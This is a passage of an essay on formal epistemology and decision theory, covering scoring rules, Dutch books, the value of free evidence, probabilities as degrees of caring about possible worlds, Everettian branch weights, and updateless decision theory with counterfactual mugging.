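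Many ordinary decisions have the same structure. In the original umbrella table, taking the umbrella leaves the walker 5 better off than leaving it at home if it rains, and 5 worse off if it stays dry. Her choice is equivalent to deciding whether to buy ten tickets on rain at 0.5 each. It depends only on whether her credence in rain is above or below 0.5, so moving from 0.6 to 0.99 would gain her nothing even if it did rain. Precision becomes useful when she doesn't yet know which decisions her credence will guide.

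The prices need not be equally likely, and more may be at stake at some prices than at others. Let m(c) be the weight on decisions with price c, which combines how likely the agent is to face them with how much they matter. Her expected losses are then

- if E is true: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) m(c) dc
- if E is false: ∫₀ᵖ c m(c) dc

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved a theorem that links these losses to scoring rules. As Levinstein presents it, every such weighting yields a proper scoring rule, under which an agent expects no other credence to score better than her own. The rule is strictly proper if the weight is positive at almost every price. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper rule comes from such a weighting.

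| Scoring rule | Weight on price c | Loss at credence 0.7 if E is true | Loss at credence 0.7 if E is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the Brier score | 1 | 0.045 | 0.245 |
| Logarithmic | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| Spherical | 1/(2c² − 2c + 1)^(3/2) | 0.081 | 0.606 |

The logarithmic rule puts most weight on prices near 0 and 1, and the spherical rule on prices near 1/2. Levinstein concludes that an agent's choice of scoring rule should reflect the decisions she expects to face. Whether his credence that his house will burn down this year is 0.01 or 0.0001 affects how much he would pay for insurance, so something like the logarithmic rule is suitable. The spherical rule is a better fit for rain, because his plans depend on whether rain is more likely than not. He would also give his credence in rain more weight than his credence that the Sahara has an odd number of grains of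 sand.

The choice of scoring rule can change which evidence is worth having. In one of Levinstein's examples, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her team will win tonight. She can either find out who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a 20% chance of learning the result and otherwise learn nothing. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1875 for the first option and 0.2 for the second, so she should find out who is pitching. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected scores are about 0.56 and 0.55, so she should take the chance. The logarithmic rule gives more weight to near-certainty, which is worth more when decisions depend on extreme probabilities.

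Other comparisons have the same result under every strictly proper rule. Suppose Alice would adopt either Bob's or Carol's credence if she heard it. She knows that Bob's is 0.6 or 0.4 and Carol's is 0.8 or 0.2. She should expect Carol's credence to be more accurate, and expect to do better by using it, whatever she has to decide.

This does not prove that accuracy has only practical value, and Levinstein does not claim that it does. The same formula could measure both a practical loss and a distance from the truth that matters in itself. But the pragmatist can explain why the measure must be proper and give a reason for choosing one proper measure over another, while Joyce and Pettigrew have to find their reasons elsewhere.

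### Why have probabilities at all?

In his derivation, Levinstein assumes that the agent already has coherent credences and maximises expected utility. He defends the assumption with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an incoherent agent will accept one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. The walker with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay 0.6 for a ticket on rain and 0.6 for a ticket on no rain. She would spend 1.2 and receive 1, whatever the weather.

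Pruss points out that someone with inconsistent credences could avoid losses like this by using a different rule to turn them into decisions. He thinks such a person also has plausible replies to the accuracy arguments, which he considers only weak evidence for coherence. Demski (2018) argues in *Complete Class* that if only consequences matter, the walker has no reason to change her actual decisions to avoid losses in a betting game she will never play.

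Demski prefers a theorem about the options an agent actually has. An option is *admissible* if no other option does at least as well in every state and better in some. Suppose there are two possible states and three options:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 1 |

Neither B nor C is better than A in both states. But tossing a fair coin to choose between B and C has an expected value of 5.5 in each state, so A is not admissible once we allow random choices. A is also not the best option for any credence x in state 1, because B has an expected value of 10 − 9x and C has an expected value of 1 + 9x, and at least one of these is always 5.5 or more.

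The *complete class theorem* generalises the example. If there are finitely many states and actions, an option is admissible exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability function that gives every state a positive probability. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved an early version for statistical procedures. He showed that, under weak conditions, any procedure has an alternative that is optimal for some prior and does at least as well whatever the truth is.

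To find the probabilities, we can plot each option by its utilities in the two states. Choosing at random between options gives the points on the straight lines between them, so the available options form a region without dents. If an option is admissible, this region contains no point that improves on it, so we can draw a straight line through the option that separates the region from the better points. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, and scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives the probabilities. Along the line through B and C, for example, each unit gained in state 2 means one unit lost in state 1, so both states have a weight of 1/2.

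The agent can see that another of her own options is better whatever the truth is, so the proof doesn't need a bookmaker. It does need random choices, which seem to bring in probabilities that the theorem is supposed to derive. Demski sketches a way to avoid this by including the coin-toss results in the description of the states. He also admits that the case for probability is weaker when the sets of states and actions are unbounded.

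Like Savage's axioms, the theorem allows almost any prior, including one that makes rain nearly certain under a clear sky. It also doesn't establish that the weights are forecasts. Demski shows that the same proof works if we replace the states with people and the options with collective decisions. The weights then measure how much each person's interests count.

### The value of free evidence

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good gave agents who care about consequences a reason to improve their credences before acting. He proved that the expected utility of looking at free evidence and then choosing is never lower than that of choosing immediately. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits Savage with the same result and extends it to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain.

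Suppose the original walker, with a credence of 0.6 in rain, can hear a weather forecast before she packs. She thinks forecasts of rain and dry weather are equally likely. A forecast of rain would raise her credence to 0.9, and a forecast of dry weather would lower it to 0.3. If she chooses now, she will take the umbrella, which is worth 5. If she listens first, she will take it after a forecast of rain, which is worth 5, and leave it after a forecast of dry weather, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Listening is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6. If neither forecast could move her credence below 0.5, she would take the umbrella anyway, and listening would be worth 5.

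In general, an agent that chooses now picks the one act with the highest average value across the possible pieces of evidence. If it looks at the evidence first, it can pick the best act for each piece, so the average value of its choices can't be lower.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The evidence costs nothing, including time and missed opportunities.
- Looking affects neither the relevant facts nor the value of the outcomes.
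- The agent will update by *conditionalisation*, which means replacing her credence in each proposition with her earlier credence in it given the evidence, and will then maximise expected utility.
- Exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence is true, and she will learn which.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography unless he learned who the villain was, so he should refuse a free plot summary. Schwarz also considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken her response to this offer into account. Under evidential decision theory, she should not look. Once she knew what was in the box, she would take both boxes, so her looking would be evidence that the box is empty.

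Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, challenge the last assumption with an unmarked clock. Its single hand points in one of sixty directions, and someone who glances at it can only narrow the direction to three adjacent ones. If the hand is at 53, her evidence is that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so her credence that the number is even rises to about 0.67. Suppose that, before looking, she is offered two bets that cost 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other if it is even. Neither is worth buying at that point. But if she looks, she will always buy the losing one, and she knows this in advance. The example assumes that she can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. Ahmed and Salow accept that this is controversial, but point out that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on how the controversy is resolved.

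When its assumptions hold, Good's theorem gives a practical reason to become more accurate. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved a counterpart for accuracy, showing that under any proper scoring rule, an agent expects conditionalisation to give her the most accurate credences. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) treats the pragmatic and epistemic values of information in turn. But Good's theorem and the Greaves–Wallace result both use the agent's own expectations. If the walker has a credence of 1 in rain, conditionalising on any evidence to which she gives a positive probability will leave it at 1. She therefore expects no benefit from the forecast, either in accuracy or in staying dry.

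### When a false belief pays

Suppose an eccentric offers the walker $1,000 to be certain that it is raining when she can see that it isn't. If beliefs are only a means to her ends, it seems she should take a pill that would make her certain. Accuracy theorists can reply that the money is the *wrong kind of reason* for belief. It gives her a reason to want the belief, and perhaps to take the pill, but it has no bearing on whether it is raining.

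Levinstein's derivation does not apply to this case, because he assumes that the value of an outcome does not depend on what the agent believes, so her credences affect her only through the choices they lead to. He makes the assumption for simplicity, but a pragmatist who thinks that all value is practical can't treat the $1,000 as irrelevant. She can say that the belief would be a bad guide to packing but still worth having overall. I doubt that this is a serious problem for her, since an accuracy theorist could also advise taking the pill. The two disagree about whether the resulting belief would be irrational.

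Greaves devised a harder case in which the reward is accuracy itself. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − x/2 of coming out. If she sets x to 1, each has an even chance. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, which gives an expected total Brier score of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, where lower is more accurate. If she sets x to 0, all ten are certain to come out. She scores 1 for a credence that contradicts what she sees and 0 for the rest, a total of 1.

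So if rationality means maximising overall accuracy, Emily should deny what she can plainly see. Joyce and Weatherson note that this is the only one of Greaves's five cases that is a problem for every form of consequentialism she discusses. The accuracy theorist can't dismiss the reward as merely practical.

One response is that beliefs and actions have different *directions of fit*. An action is supposed to change the world to suit the agent, whereas a belief is supposed to match the world as it is. Jason Konek and Levinstein argue on this basis that different principles govern beliefs and actions. Kurt Sylvan holds that accuracy is a value to respect rather than promote, much as someone who respects promises won't break one to get other people to keep theirs. On either view, Emily should believe that the child is there. But the dominance argument's central principle comes from the theory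 of action, so anyone who separates belief from action this sharply needs another reason to apply that principle to belief.

Joyce and Pettigrew keep the two closer together, even in a case where this has a surprising result. A mind-reader controls whether a proposition X is true. He makes X true if your credence is 0.8 in X and 0.1 in its negation. If you have any other credences, he makes X false if your credence in X is above 0.5 and true otherwise. The credences 0.8 and 0.1 are incoherent, and 0.85 and 0.15 have a better (lower) Brier score whether X is true or false. But if you switched to them, the mind-reader would make X false, and your score would go from 0.05 to 1.445. Joyce and Pettigrew agree that only the incoherent credences are rational here, and restrict the dominance argument to cases where having a credence doesn't affect the facts. Michael Caie and Selim Berker think the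 argument should be abandoned. The pragmatist can't easily avoid the problem either, because Levinstein's derivation also assumes that the agent's credences don't affect the events they are about.

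## Can a probability be a degree of caring about a possible world?

On one interpretation of probability, the walker's probability of 0.6 for rain measures how much she cares about the possible worlds in which it rains, compared with those in which it stays dry. On this reading, a credence can't be closer to the truth or further from it, though both sides of the argument about accuracy assume that it can.

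### Dai's four interpretations

The proposal comes from Wei Dai, whose *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) treats probabilities as weights on possible worlds, where a world is a complete history of everything that happens. He lists four things the weights might mean, all of which he had considered or held at some point.

| Which worlds are real? | What does a world's weight measure? | What is the difficulty? |
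| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Belief that this is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and we were lucky that it contains life |
| All | Belief that this is the one I am in | Before observing anything, I have no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| All, but some more than others | How real the world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
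| All | How much I care about the world | It seems arbitrary which worlds I care about, but perhaps values are allowed to be arbitrary |

Every row of the table has the same problem. The initial weights are supposed to express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. One popular choice, the *universal distribution*, imagines feeding random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and treats the output as the history of a world. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple worlds get more weight. But there are many such machines, and the weights depend on which one we use, so we still have to explain where the information for choosing a machine came from. Dai considers the answer that evolution built it into our genes, but replies that we can trust the genes only if evolution itself works roughly like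 Bayesian updating, in which case it needed initial weights too.

Dai leaned towards the fourth interpretation because it best allows for arbitrariness. He admitted that it adds another hard problem to those we classify as "values", where it may never be solved.

We can interpret a probability as a degree of caring because an agent's choices fix only the product of a world's probability and its utility, as the rescaled umbrella table showed. We can therefore count the probability as part of what she values without changing anything she does. But the usual reading fits her choices equally well, so this gives us no reason to switch.

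### Caring about heads without wanting heads

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed the idea on the forum LessWrong in 2014. If he gives a biased coin a 90% probability of landing heads, then on his account he cares nine times as much about the worlds where it lands heads as about the worlds where it lands tails. If every dollar is equally useful to him, he will give up any amount less than $9 in the tails worlds to gain $1 in the heads worlds.

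That doesn't mean he wants the coin to land heads. If he has no money on it, he may value a heads world and a tails world equally. A football fan who wants her team to win, by contrast, gives a higher utility to the worlds in which it does. If she instead gave those worlds all the *weight*, nothing that happened after a defeat would matter to her, and she would plan as though victory were certain.

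Treating probabilities as degrees of caring, as Garrabrant does, wouldn't make someone worse at poker, though one commenter objected that people who confuse what they want with what is likely will lose a lot of games. Suppose a player needs one of nine hearts among 46 unseen cards, and must pay $10 for a chance at a pot of $50. If she cares equally about every order of the deck, the worlds in which she wins have a total weight of 9/46 and those in which she loses have 37/46. Calling is worth (9 × $50 − 37 × $10)/46, or about $1.74, so she should call, and an ordinary player would reach that answer by the same calculation.

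The commenter's other example was a student who has a 60% chance of passing a history test if he doesn't study and an 80% chance if he does. The proposal replaces predictions of which world is actual with degrees of caring, but it still requires predicting what an act would do in each world. To say that studying leads to a pass in worlds with a total weight of 0.8, the student has to know what studying would lead to in each world, and he can't learn that from how much he cares about that world.

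### Can a belief still be mistaken?

If probabilities are weights of concern, it seems that people with different beliefs just care about different worlds, and none of them is wrong. Garrabrant answers with a distinction from the theory of value between *terminal* values, which are things we want for their own sake, and *instrumental* values, which are things we want because we think they will help us get something else. An instrumental value can be mistaken. Someone who takes a useless medicine to get well is wrong about the medicine, even if there is nothing wrong with wanting to be well.

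Garrabrant divides beliefs in the same way. A *terminal belief* is a basic tendency to care more about some worlds than others, such as a preference for simple ones. An *instrumental belief* is one you hold because you think your terminal beliefs imply it. Suppose you believe Garrabrant's coin is fair because you prefer simple worlds, in which coins tend to behave as they have in the past. But you have overlooked that he picked the coin for a thought experiment. Your belief that the coin is fair doesn't follow from your preference for simple worlds, so it is wrong. The preference itself can't be wrong if it is terminal.

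Garrabrant says this is the familiar difference between an axiom and a deduction. His answer explains how someone can reason badly, but not how someone can reason well and still be far from the truth. The walker who is certain of a downpour under a clear sky may share the usual preference for simple worlds and have misjudged what it implies, in which case Garrabrant can correct her. But he can't correct her if she cares only about worlds where it rains that day. He accepts that, likewise, someone who has a consistent idea of God and cares only about worlds where God exists should act as though God exists, and is not objectively wrong.

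### Are there only decisions?

A commenter called Squark went further and claimed that there are no meaningful subjective expectations, only answers to questions about what to do. His example is a coin that is equally likely to be fair or biased to land tails 90% of the time. Normally, you would learn which coin you have by watching it land. But suppose you are split into nine copies only when it lands tails.

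You see one toss land tails. By the usual calculation, the probability that the coin is fair falls from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36. However, the copying affects how many people see each result. With a fair coin, an average of nine people see tails for every one who sees heads, so you might say that you had a 90% chance of seeing tails. With the biased coin, that chance is about 98.8%. Using these figures, the probability that the coin is fair falls only to about 0.48. Which calculation should you use?

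Squark thinks the question has no answer until someone specifies a decision. Suppose a coin known to be fair has been tossed, and each copy, before looking, may buy a ticket that pays $1 if it landed tails. If you want to maximise the copies' total winnings, the break-even price is 90 cents, because nine copies collect after tails and only one loses after heads. If you care about their average winnings, it is 50 cents. Once you know how to combine the winnings, you know what to pay, and it is unclear what question remains.

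But both prices depend on giving heads and tails equal weight. Squark's approach removes the expectation about what *you* will see but keeps a weight on each way the world might go. He takes these weights from a simplicity prior like Dai's universal distribution and thinks they measure how real each possibility is. This is Dai's third interpretation, while Garrabrant holds the fourth.

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi (2026) also turns questions about probability into questions about choice. He tries to define a person's probability as the odds at which she would be indifferent to a bet, and finds that these odds depend on the prize. For example, someone choosing between a dollar if there is no hyperinflation and ten dollars if there is will consider that ten dollars buys little during hyperinflation.

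Prizes that can't lose their purchasing power create a different problem, which Matolcsi illustrates with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. Over the next two days, they wake her once if it landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and each time they give her a drug that makes her forget the waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should think the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes. If she bets money on heads at every waking, she breaks even on average when each winning bet pays her $2 and each losing bet takes $1, because she loses twice after tails. These odds correspond to a probability of 1/3.

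Now suppose the prize is a piece of chocolate. At each waking she chooses between getting it if the coin landed heads and getting it if a random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p at which she has no preference.

- If eating two chocolates and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, the random number is worth ½p + ½(2p) and the coin is worth ½. These are equal when p = 1/3.
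- If the second identical experience adds nothing, only the chance of at least one chocolate matters. The random number is then worth ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²), which equals ½ when p is about 0.382.

Matolcsi's own view is in between, so his probability of heads would be too. He then tries a prize that nothing on Earth can affect, a happy planet appearing far away. This works for rain and hyperinflation but fails for whether we live in a simulation, because the planet's value may depend on whether it appears inside or outside the simulation. He therefore keeps probabilities for mundane questions, assuming that the world is material and not a simulation. For other questions, he asks exactly what the bet is or what action he has to choose.

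This conclusion is narrower than his title suggests, and one commenter read the post as criticizing certain frameworks rather than probabilistic reasoning in general. Another argued that quantum physics rules out perfect copies, so human beings can't have exactly the same experience twice and two chocolates clearly count double. A third pointed out that people should have good reasons for betting as they do, and that talk of what we anticipate at least hints at those reasons. This third criticism seems right. Beauty can calculate p only because she already knows that the coin is fair and how often the random number will fall below any given value. She is using the bets to measure one uncertain judgement against others that she has to make without them.

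### A caring measure over quantum branches

In the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, many worlds are real and have weights, and every possible result of a measurement happens in its own branch of the world. Physicists normally calculate a result's probability by squaring the size of a number called its amplitude, a procedure known as the *Born rule*. But what could a 70% probability mean if the other result is also certain to happen?

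Hilary Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, proposes that the weight of a branch of the multiverse is the degree to which a rational person cares about that branch. She imagines being asked to sign a form before someone measures the spin of a particle. If she signs, her successor in the "spin-up" branch will be force-fed olives, which she hates, and her successor in the "spin-down" branch will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither successor will get anything. Say that chocolate is worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If the spin-down branch has a weight of 0.7 and the spin-up branch 0.3, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and not signing is worth 0, so she should sign.

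Simon Saunders and David Wallace had argued that a person about to branch should feel unsure which successor she will become. Greaves replies that the person has nothing to be uncertain about, because one can be uncertain only about a fact one doesn't know, and there is no such fact here. Both successors are the person's future selves, and she has the same reason to care about them as anyone has to care about a single future self.

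David Deutsch and Wallace offer a proof that the agent should care about the branches in proportion to their weights, even though they are equally real. Suppose one result has a weight of 1/3 and the other 2/3. We can carry out the measurement in a way that splits the second result into two branches, which gives three branches of equal weight. By symmetry, the agent should care equally about all three, and so twice as much about the second result. The proof then assumes *measurement neutrality*, the principle that it doesn't matter how one carries out a given measurement. So she should also care twice as much about the second result when the measurement produces only two branches. Brown and Ben Porath, in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, quote Deutsch comparing the proof to deriving an ought from an is.

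Greaves accepts that the proof is valid but thinks it can't persuade someone who cares equally about each branch. That person will give the results weights of 1/3 and 2/3 in the three-branch measurement and 1/2 each in the two-branch one, and so will reject measurement neutrality. She objects to counting branches because their number isn't well defined. Branching is gradual, and small changes in how we divide the world can greatly alter the count while leaving the total weight of each result the same. Since nobody has found another plausible rule, she suggests accepting the Born rule as more or less basic, much as we already care about our own futures without being able to prove that we should.

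Greaves makes a good case that weights of concern can guide decisions without uncertainty. But her agents have much less freedom than Garrabrant's to choose their weights, because the weights come from physics and an agent who ignores them is irrational. The weights also cover only the branches within one theory. The truth of quantum mechanics is still a matter of ordinary credence, and Greaves needs experiments to be able to raise that credence. She conjectures that they can, because someone who bets according to her concern for each branch will lose money in every branch unless she updates her credence in the theory by conditionalisation. Greaves admits that this argument doesn't work against someone who refuses to treat the result as relevant and keeps her old credence, and she leaves the question open.

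### One universe, and the digits of pi

Most people who wonder whether it will rain think there is one universe and that they are uncertain about it. A commenter on Garrabrant's post pressed this point by contrasting two beliefs. Someone might be 99% sure that divine intervention next week is impossible, because there is probably no God who intervenes. Or she might think that a God intervenes about once every hundred weeks. These beliefs describe very different universes, and which one we live in doesn't depend on anybody's state of mind.

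A theory of weights can represent the difference. In the first case, 99% of the weight is on worlds with no interventions. In the second, all of it is on worlds with occasional interventions. The two cases lead to similar bets about next week but different bets about next year, because the weight on a year without any intervention is at least 99% in the first case and about 59% (0.99 to the power of 52) in the second.

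The reply to the rest of the objection was that we don't live in a single universe, because we exist in every universe consistent with our experience. If this is true, the walker who ignores dry worlds helps some of her counterparts and burdens others, which looks like a choice about values. But if only one world is real and it is dry, she carries an umbrella all day without needing it, and it is just as heavy however little she cares about dry worlds. Garrabrant's view is much easier to accept for someone who already believes the other worlds are real.

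Mathematical uncertainty is a problem for the view that probabilities are degrees of caring about possible worlds. A commenter asked whether Garrabrant cares as much about worlds where the 10,000th digit of pi is 3 as about worlds where it is 7. The digit is the same in every consistent world, so he can't divide his concern between worlds with different digits. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit still needs odds to bet on it. Garrabrant answered that he keeps ordinary probabilities for uncertainty about logic and mathematics, and treats only uncertainty about which world one is in as a matter of value. He was open to changing his mind if he came to believe that inconsistent worlds exist.

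This exception may be larger than it looks. An instrumental belief is supposed to follow from a terminal one, but nobody can work out everything a preference for simple worlds implies about tomorrow's weather. Someone who says rain is 60% likely is partly guessing at the result of a calculation she can't complete. That part of her uncertainty is ordinary probability by Garrabrant's own rule, and she can be more or less accurate about it.

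### Why should concern follow observed frequencies?

Suppose it has rained on 60 of the last 100 days that began like today. A forecaster will treat this record as evidence about today's weather, but it is less obvious why the record should affect how much anyone *cares* about worlds where it rains today.

Garrabrant's theory can explain indirectly why someone would bet in line with past frequencies. The record rules out worlds with a different history, and the pattern tends to continue in the simpler worlds that remain. A person who prefers simple worlds will care more about those, so her concern follows the frequencies. Someone who prefers worlds in which patterns break down will look at the same record and bet the other way. An ordinary believer could also start from a strange prior, but we could at least say that he is probably wrong about the world. Garrabrant can say only that the person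 who prefers broken patterns will do badly in the worlds that the rest of us care about.

A commenter on Dai's post asked why, if probabilities are degrees of caring, he shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything turns out as he likes. Dai answered that those were not the commenter's actual values. He asked whether the commenter would put his money into lottery tickets if he became convinced that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai said, the commenter already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter agreed that this was a good point, but said that when he had tried wishing for things, they hadn't happened. He took this as evidence that his experience would continue in a simple world, which he admitted was rather like saying that only one simple world is real.

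Matolcsi gives a different answer in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, a later post in the same series. He doesn't find simplicity especially worth caring about. He could instead rank worlds by how dramatic they are and give half the weight to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on. He thinks it is cheating to start with a preference for simple worlds, because people find simplicity appealing only after seeing how well it works in physics. He estimates that simple worlds get about 0.1% of his concern.

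What he observes changes which worlds he can help. The most dramatic worlds might contain dragons that defy gravity, but he sees objects fall at the same rate. He still cares about dramatic worlds, but someone with his evidence probably can't do much for them. Using numbers that he says are more or less made up, he supposes there is only a 0.1% chance that the best way to help any other kind of world is through one that looks simple. He reduces this to a quarter of that value because such stories are so contrived. His influence through simple worlds is then 0.1%, and his influence on all the others is about 0.025%, so simple worlds account for 80% of the total. He raises this to about 99% to allow for how little he knows about helping the others.

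The calculation explains how a person could care mostly about strange worlds and still pack according to the weather forecast. But it relies on judgements about how likely an action is to help a dramatic world when the surroundings look ordinary. Matolcsi calls these judgements weights too, though they function as predictions. A critic of his first post thought the word "caring" caused the confusion. The critic is confident that the sun will rise tomorrow because he finds the norms behind induction intuitive, not because he especially cares about worlds with sunrises. He thinks confidence and caring are different attitudes, even though neither can be proved correct from evidence and logic alone.

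## Does choosing whole policies remove the need for accurate beliefs?

If probabilities measure how much an agent cares about different worlds, the agent doesn't have to change them after observing something. A walker who sees a dry street learns that she can't help anyone in the worlds where it is raining, but she can still care about those worlds as much as before. An agent that follows updateless decision theory also keeps its prior fixed, however it interprets that prior. Because it never revises its credences, it may seem not to need accurate ones.

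### How an updateless agent chooses

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a prior over everything that might happen, including everything the agent might observe.
2. List the policies, each of which assigns an action to every possible observation.
3. Score each policy by its expected utility under the prior, counting what happens after every observation.
4. Keep the policy with the highest score. When an observation arrives, do what that policy assigns to it.

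The walker from the earlier example can hear a weather forecast before she packs. Her prior covers four cases: a forecast of rain followed by rain (0.45) or dry weather (0.05), and a forecast of dry weather followed by rain (0.15) or dry weather (0.35). With two forecasts and two acts, she has four policies.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the umbrella | 1 × 5 | 5 |
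| Always leave it | 0.4 × 10 | 4 |
| Take it only if the forecast is rain | 0.5 × 5 + 0.35 × 10 | 6 |
| Take it only if the forecast is dry | 0.5 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 | 3 |

She decides to take the umbrella only if the forecast is rain. If she then hears a dry forecast, she leaves it at home without calculating that the probability of rain has fallen to 0.3. Her prior still implies that number, because 0.15 divided by 0.5 is 0.3.

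A walker who updated would have acted the same way. A policy's score is a sum with one term for each forecast, and she can maximise each term separately. Updating divides the term for the forecast she heard by the probability of hearing it, which doesn't change which act is best. But this only works if the result of acting on one observation doesn't depend on what she would have done after another.

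According to LessWrong, Dai's original version did not update its credences on the observation. It still chose one output at a time rather than comparing whole policies, and in some cases it failed to coordinate with itself. Suppose two copies of a program receive the numbers 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one answers A and the other B. Each copy has to guess the other's answer and has no reason to prefer either letter. If both break ties alphabetically, both answer A and lose. A program that compares policies can select "A for 1, B for 2", and both copies will follow it.

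McAllister writes the score of a policy f in this corrected version as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a complete record of how the programs the agent cares about might run, and U(E) is its utility. M(f, E) is the probability that they would run that way if the agent followed f. Dai attributes these probabilities to a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works. Other designs rely on formal proofs about the agent's own output. An updateless agent therefore gives up only the revised credences. It still needs a prior and has to predict what would follow from each policy.

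### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which updating changes the decision. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, it appeared five months before Dai's post. Omega, an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. She learns all this after the coin has landed tails.

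| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected gain before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If she updates, her credence in tails is 1, and paying just loses her $100. Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse at this point, although, according to LessWrong, both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. With advance notice she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she didn't pay, but Nesov's agent hears about the game too late to do that. An updateless agent pays without a contract, because it scores both policies with the coin's prior probability of 1/2.

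Nesov adds that the coin may be deterministic, landing tails in almost every branch of the quantum multiverse, so the agent can't console herself with the thought that many of her counterparts are collecting $10,000. One commenter defended paying by imagining that Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but I predicted that you would refuse to pay." You would then wish you were someone who pays, which requires paying when the coin lands tails. Another commenter replied that the coin has already landed tails, and paying $100 won't improve anyone's chances of anything.

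A symmetrical version of the game makes refusal harder to defend. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid after the opposite result. People who always pay end up $9,900 richer, while people who consider only the actual result gain nothing. A refuser can't reply that she did better given how the coin landed.

The updateless agent still has to forecast Omega's behaviour. *Towards a New Decision Theory* models the game as a short program with a subroutine for Omega's prediction, and the agent must examine the subroutine to judge its accuracy. Suppose being someone who pays raises the chance of getting the prize after heads from q to r. Paying is worthwhile if 0.5 × $10,000 × (r − q) exceeds 0.5 × $100, so r − q must be greater than 0.01. A weak predictor is therefore enough to make paying worthwhile, but the agent still needs to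 know whether Omega predicts at all.

The decision also depends on what else the prior includes. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who *wouldn't* have paid Omega. If the prior probability of meeting No-mega is p and that of meeting Omega is 1 − p, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent that met Omega would normally stop giving weight to No-mega, but an updateless agent keeps the weight it started with. Another commenter asked why anyone would use an old prior instead of her current credences. The reply was that a reasonable prior makes meeting Omega much more likely than meeting Omega while No-mega is watching, so Omega should mostly determine the policy. That may be right, but it depends on which prior is reasonable, and an updateless agent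 can't correct its prior later.

### Does a single choice need expected utility?

Nesov has since argued that updatelessness undermines expected utility itself. The usual case for maximising expected utility relies on coherence between decisions, as in Savage's axioms. But an updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, and then carries it out. That decision has no others to cohere with, so Nesov sees no reason why the agent's preferences should take the form of expected utility. The agent's separate actions may even look incoherent. For example, handing $100 to Omega conflicts with wanting money, and makes sense only as part of the policy.

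If Nesov is right, the agent may not need a prior either, because the procedure uses the prior to supply the weights in an expected utility calculation. This would go further than Squark's claim that there are only decisions and no subjective expectations, since Squark still assigned a weight to each way the world might go.

However, the complete class theorem applies even to a single choice. If there are finitely many states and policies, and the agent can choose between policies at random, any admissible choice (one where no alternative does better in some state without doing worse in another) maximises expected utility for some positive weights on the states. In Nesov's game, paying is best for an agent that gives heads a weight above 1/101, and refusing is best for one that gives it less. So we can describe either choice as maximising expected utility, but we can't infer that the agent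 had such a weight in mind, and a single choice doesn't determine the exact weight. The theorem also assumes that the outcomes already have utilities, and Nesov could ask where those come from.

Nesov himself has doubts about where the argument leads. Some kind of consistency between an agent's actions seems to him a natural principle in its own right, even if it isn't the consistency that expected utility requires. An agent that updates has no single decision behind all its actions, but something still makes them the actions of one agent with stable preferences. He sees this as a reason to question updatelessness.

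### An update that keeps track of the other branches

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, have developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which an agent does update but still acts as its earlier self would have wanted. Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, introduces Kosoy as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

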